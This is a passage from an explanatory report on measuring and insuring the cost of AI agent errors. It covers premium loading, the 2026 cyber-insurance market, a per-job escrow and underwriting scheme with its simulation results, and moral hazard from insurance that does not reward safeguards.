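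A flat rate also doesn't reward safeguards. The company's phone calls to suppliers catch nine in ten harmful payments but would not lower its charge. The rate table could allow a discount for safeguards that an outsider can verify, such as charging $4 instead of $20 for a payment that someone confirmed by phone. The US bank proposal has a similar discount, but for a type of business rather than a safeguard.

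It seems best to use both the modeled charge and a fixed rate. A company deciding which agent to run or what to let it do needs the modeled charge, because the decision depends on details that a rate table leaves out. A fixed rate is more trustworthy for setting bonuses or for comparing companies that would each like to look safe. But nobody has the data to set good rates yet, since public records of agent losses seldom include a reliable dollar amount.

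### What an insurance premium contains

An insurer that covers an agent's errors has a reason to estimate their cost carefully, so its premium could be a check on the company's own charge. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) divide a premium into the expected payout and a *loading*, which covers the insurer's capital, administration and profit. Xu and colleagues' premium formula is similar, with a separate term for the tail. To compare a premium with its own estimate, a company has to subtract the loading from the premium and count only the losses the policy covers in its estimate.

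Suppose an insurer offers to pay the part of each loss between $100,000 and $5 million. With a tail index of 1.25, the invoice company's expected yearly loss divides like this:

| Part of each loss | Who pays | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 | company | $311,000 |
| From $100,000 to $5 million | insurer | $118,000 |
| Above $5 million | company | $71,000 |

If the insurer charges a $250,000 annual premium and usually pays out 60% of its premiums in claims, it expects to pay about $150,000 a year. That is more than the company's $118,000, so the insurer may expect a heavier tail or may have added a margin for its own uncertainty.

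The cover would be worth buying even at that price. In a year with a single loss of $13.8 million, the insurer would pay $4.9 million, so the company could hold almost $4.9 million less capital. At a 10% cost of capital, this saves about $0.48 million a year, on top of the $118,000 in expected claims. An insurer can sell the cover for less than the sum of these because it doesn't expect all its customers to have their worst year at once.

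### Who insures agent errors in 2026

Insurance for AI errors exists, but the market is young. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from August 2026 published in Claims Journal, lists Armilla AI, the reinsurer Munich Re and AXA XL as providers of dedicated cover. They cover risks such as a model that performs worse than promised, false output and copyright infringement.

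Most companies would first look to their cyber policy, which is broader and covers ransom, system recovery, legal costs, lost business and similar losses. But cyber policies are usually written for security events, such as an intrusion or a stolen password. An agent that uses access the company gave it to pay the wrong supplier may cause a loss without any such event. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla, told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some agent losses, and that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of a login.

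Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are therefore reviewing their policy wording. Most are clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policy still covers losses if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says its customers want broad cyber policies to cover AI risks, and that it is developing new coverage.

Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would exclude failures of a single model or platform that affect many customers at once. Another concerns losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not treat as cyber losses. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard clauses excluding generative AI to general liability policies, which are separate from cyber policies.

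Published premiums and coverage limits for agent errors are hard to find, so a company that wants an outside price will usually have to ask for quotes. Coverage is also likely to be small compared with the largest losses. Trout and colleagues think large companies could buy billions of dollars of agent coverage by 2030, but only if insurers work together to make agents easier to insure.

### Insurance for a single transaction

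Hua and colleagues propose a system in which a user can insure one job at a time. Their *Agentic Risk Standard* is a set of rules for who holds the money, who can release it, and who pays if the job fails. In their example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2:

1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines success.
2. The user pays the $2 fee into escrow, an account that releases money only when agreed conditions are met.
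3. An underwriter, the party that takes on the risk, asks the user for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral.
4. If both pay, the system can release the $10 to the agent. If either refuses, the job stops unless a person accepts the full risk.
5. An evaluator checks the bank's receipt. If the job succeeded, the provider gets the fee and the collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and can claim the loss up to the policy's limit, and the provider can lose the collateral.

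A job that doesn't put the user's own money or property at risk, such as making slides, needs only the escrow. The collateral gives the provider a reason to be careful, and an ordinary insurance policy might weaken that reason.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the agent handles the user's money. Jobs failed 15% of the time on average, and the typical amount was about $55. The underwriter charged the expected payout after collateral, plus a loading. Users bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium.

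With no loading, users chose cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. With a loading of 100%, users chose cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by only 24%. The underwriter made the most, $9,431, at a loading of 60%.

Hua and colleagues attribute the debt to premiums too low to cover the largest losses. But the underwriter in this run knew the exact failure probabilities, so a premium without a loading should break even on average, and the $1,412 debt could easily be bad luck. They are right that an insurer needs a loading, because one that only breaks even will eventually have a string of losses larger than its capital.

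An underwriter that mistook every risky job for a safe one charged nothing, and users chose cover for 82% of jobs. It ended $67,483 in debt. Low premiums and many customers can therefore mean that an insurer has underestimated the risk.

The simulation can't show whether the system would work for rare, large losses. If agents failed once in 50,000 jobs, as the invoice agent does, 5,000 jobs would have a 90% chance of producing no failures, and the underwriter would learn almost nothing about whether its prices were right. Hua and colleagues consider risk estimates the main obstacle, rather than the payment rules. An underwriter would need the same estimates of frequency and severity as the company does.

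### When a premium is a poor guide

A premium is only as accurate as the insurer's information, and insurers have seen few claims for agent errors. They may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

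Agent risk often has no separate insurance price. Trout and colleagues write that existing cyber and liability policies cover most of it without mentioning it or charging for it. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account may therefore see no change in its premium. The insurer may not know the agent exists, so an unchanged premium doesn't mean the insurer has judged the agent safe.

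A premium also leaves out whatever the policy excludes. In an earlier example, a faulty update misdirected 1,000 payments once in 100 years at a cost of nearly $20 million, or about $200,000 a year on average. A policy that excludes failures of the model's developer would be cheaper by at least that much, but the company would be no safer. The premium doesn't reflect losses above the policy's limit either. In the example above, losses beyond the $5 million limit determine most of the company's tail charge.

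Ames and colleagues note that insurers often contest large claims, and that a bank may have to compensate its customers long before its insurer pays, even if the policy covers the loss. Insurance policies also categorize risks differently from banks' models, so it was hard to show how much capital a policy could replace. As far as Ames and colleagues knew in 2015, no US bank had reduced its capital requirement for operational risk by buying insurance.

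Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call *moral hazard*. The invoice company's phone calls cost $200,000 a year and prevent about $450,000 of expected losses. If an insurer paid 80% of every loss and charged the same premium with or without the calls, the calls would save the company only $90,000 in losses, and it might stop making them. Expected losses would then be ten times as high, and a premium based on the years with calls would be far too low.

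The insurer can prevent this by requiring the calls, lowering the premium for companies that make them, or making the company bear more of each loss. A company could therefore ask for two quotes, one with the calls and one without. If the premiums are the same, the insurer probably hasn't looked closely at what the agent does, and its price is weak evidence about the agent's risk.
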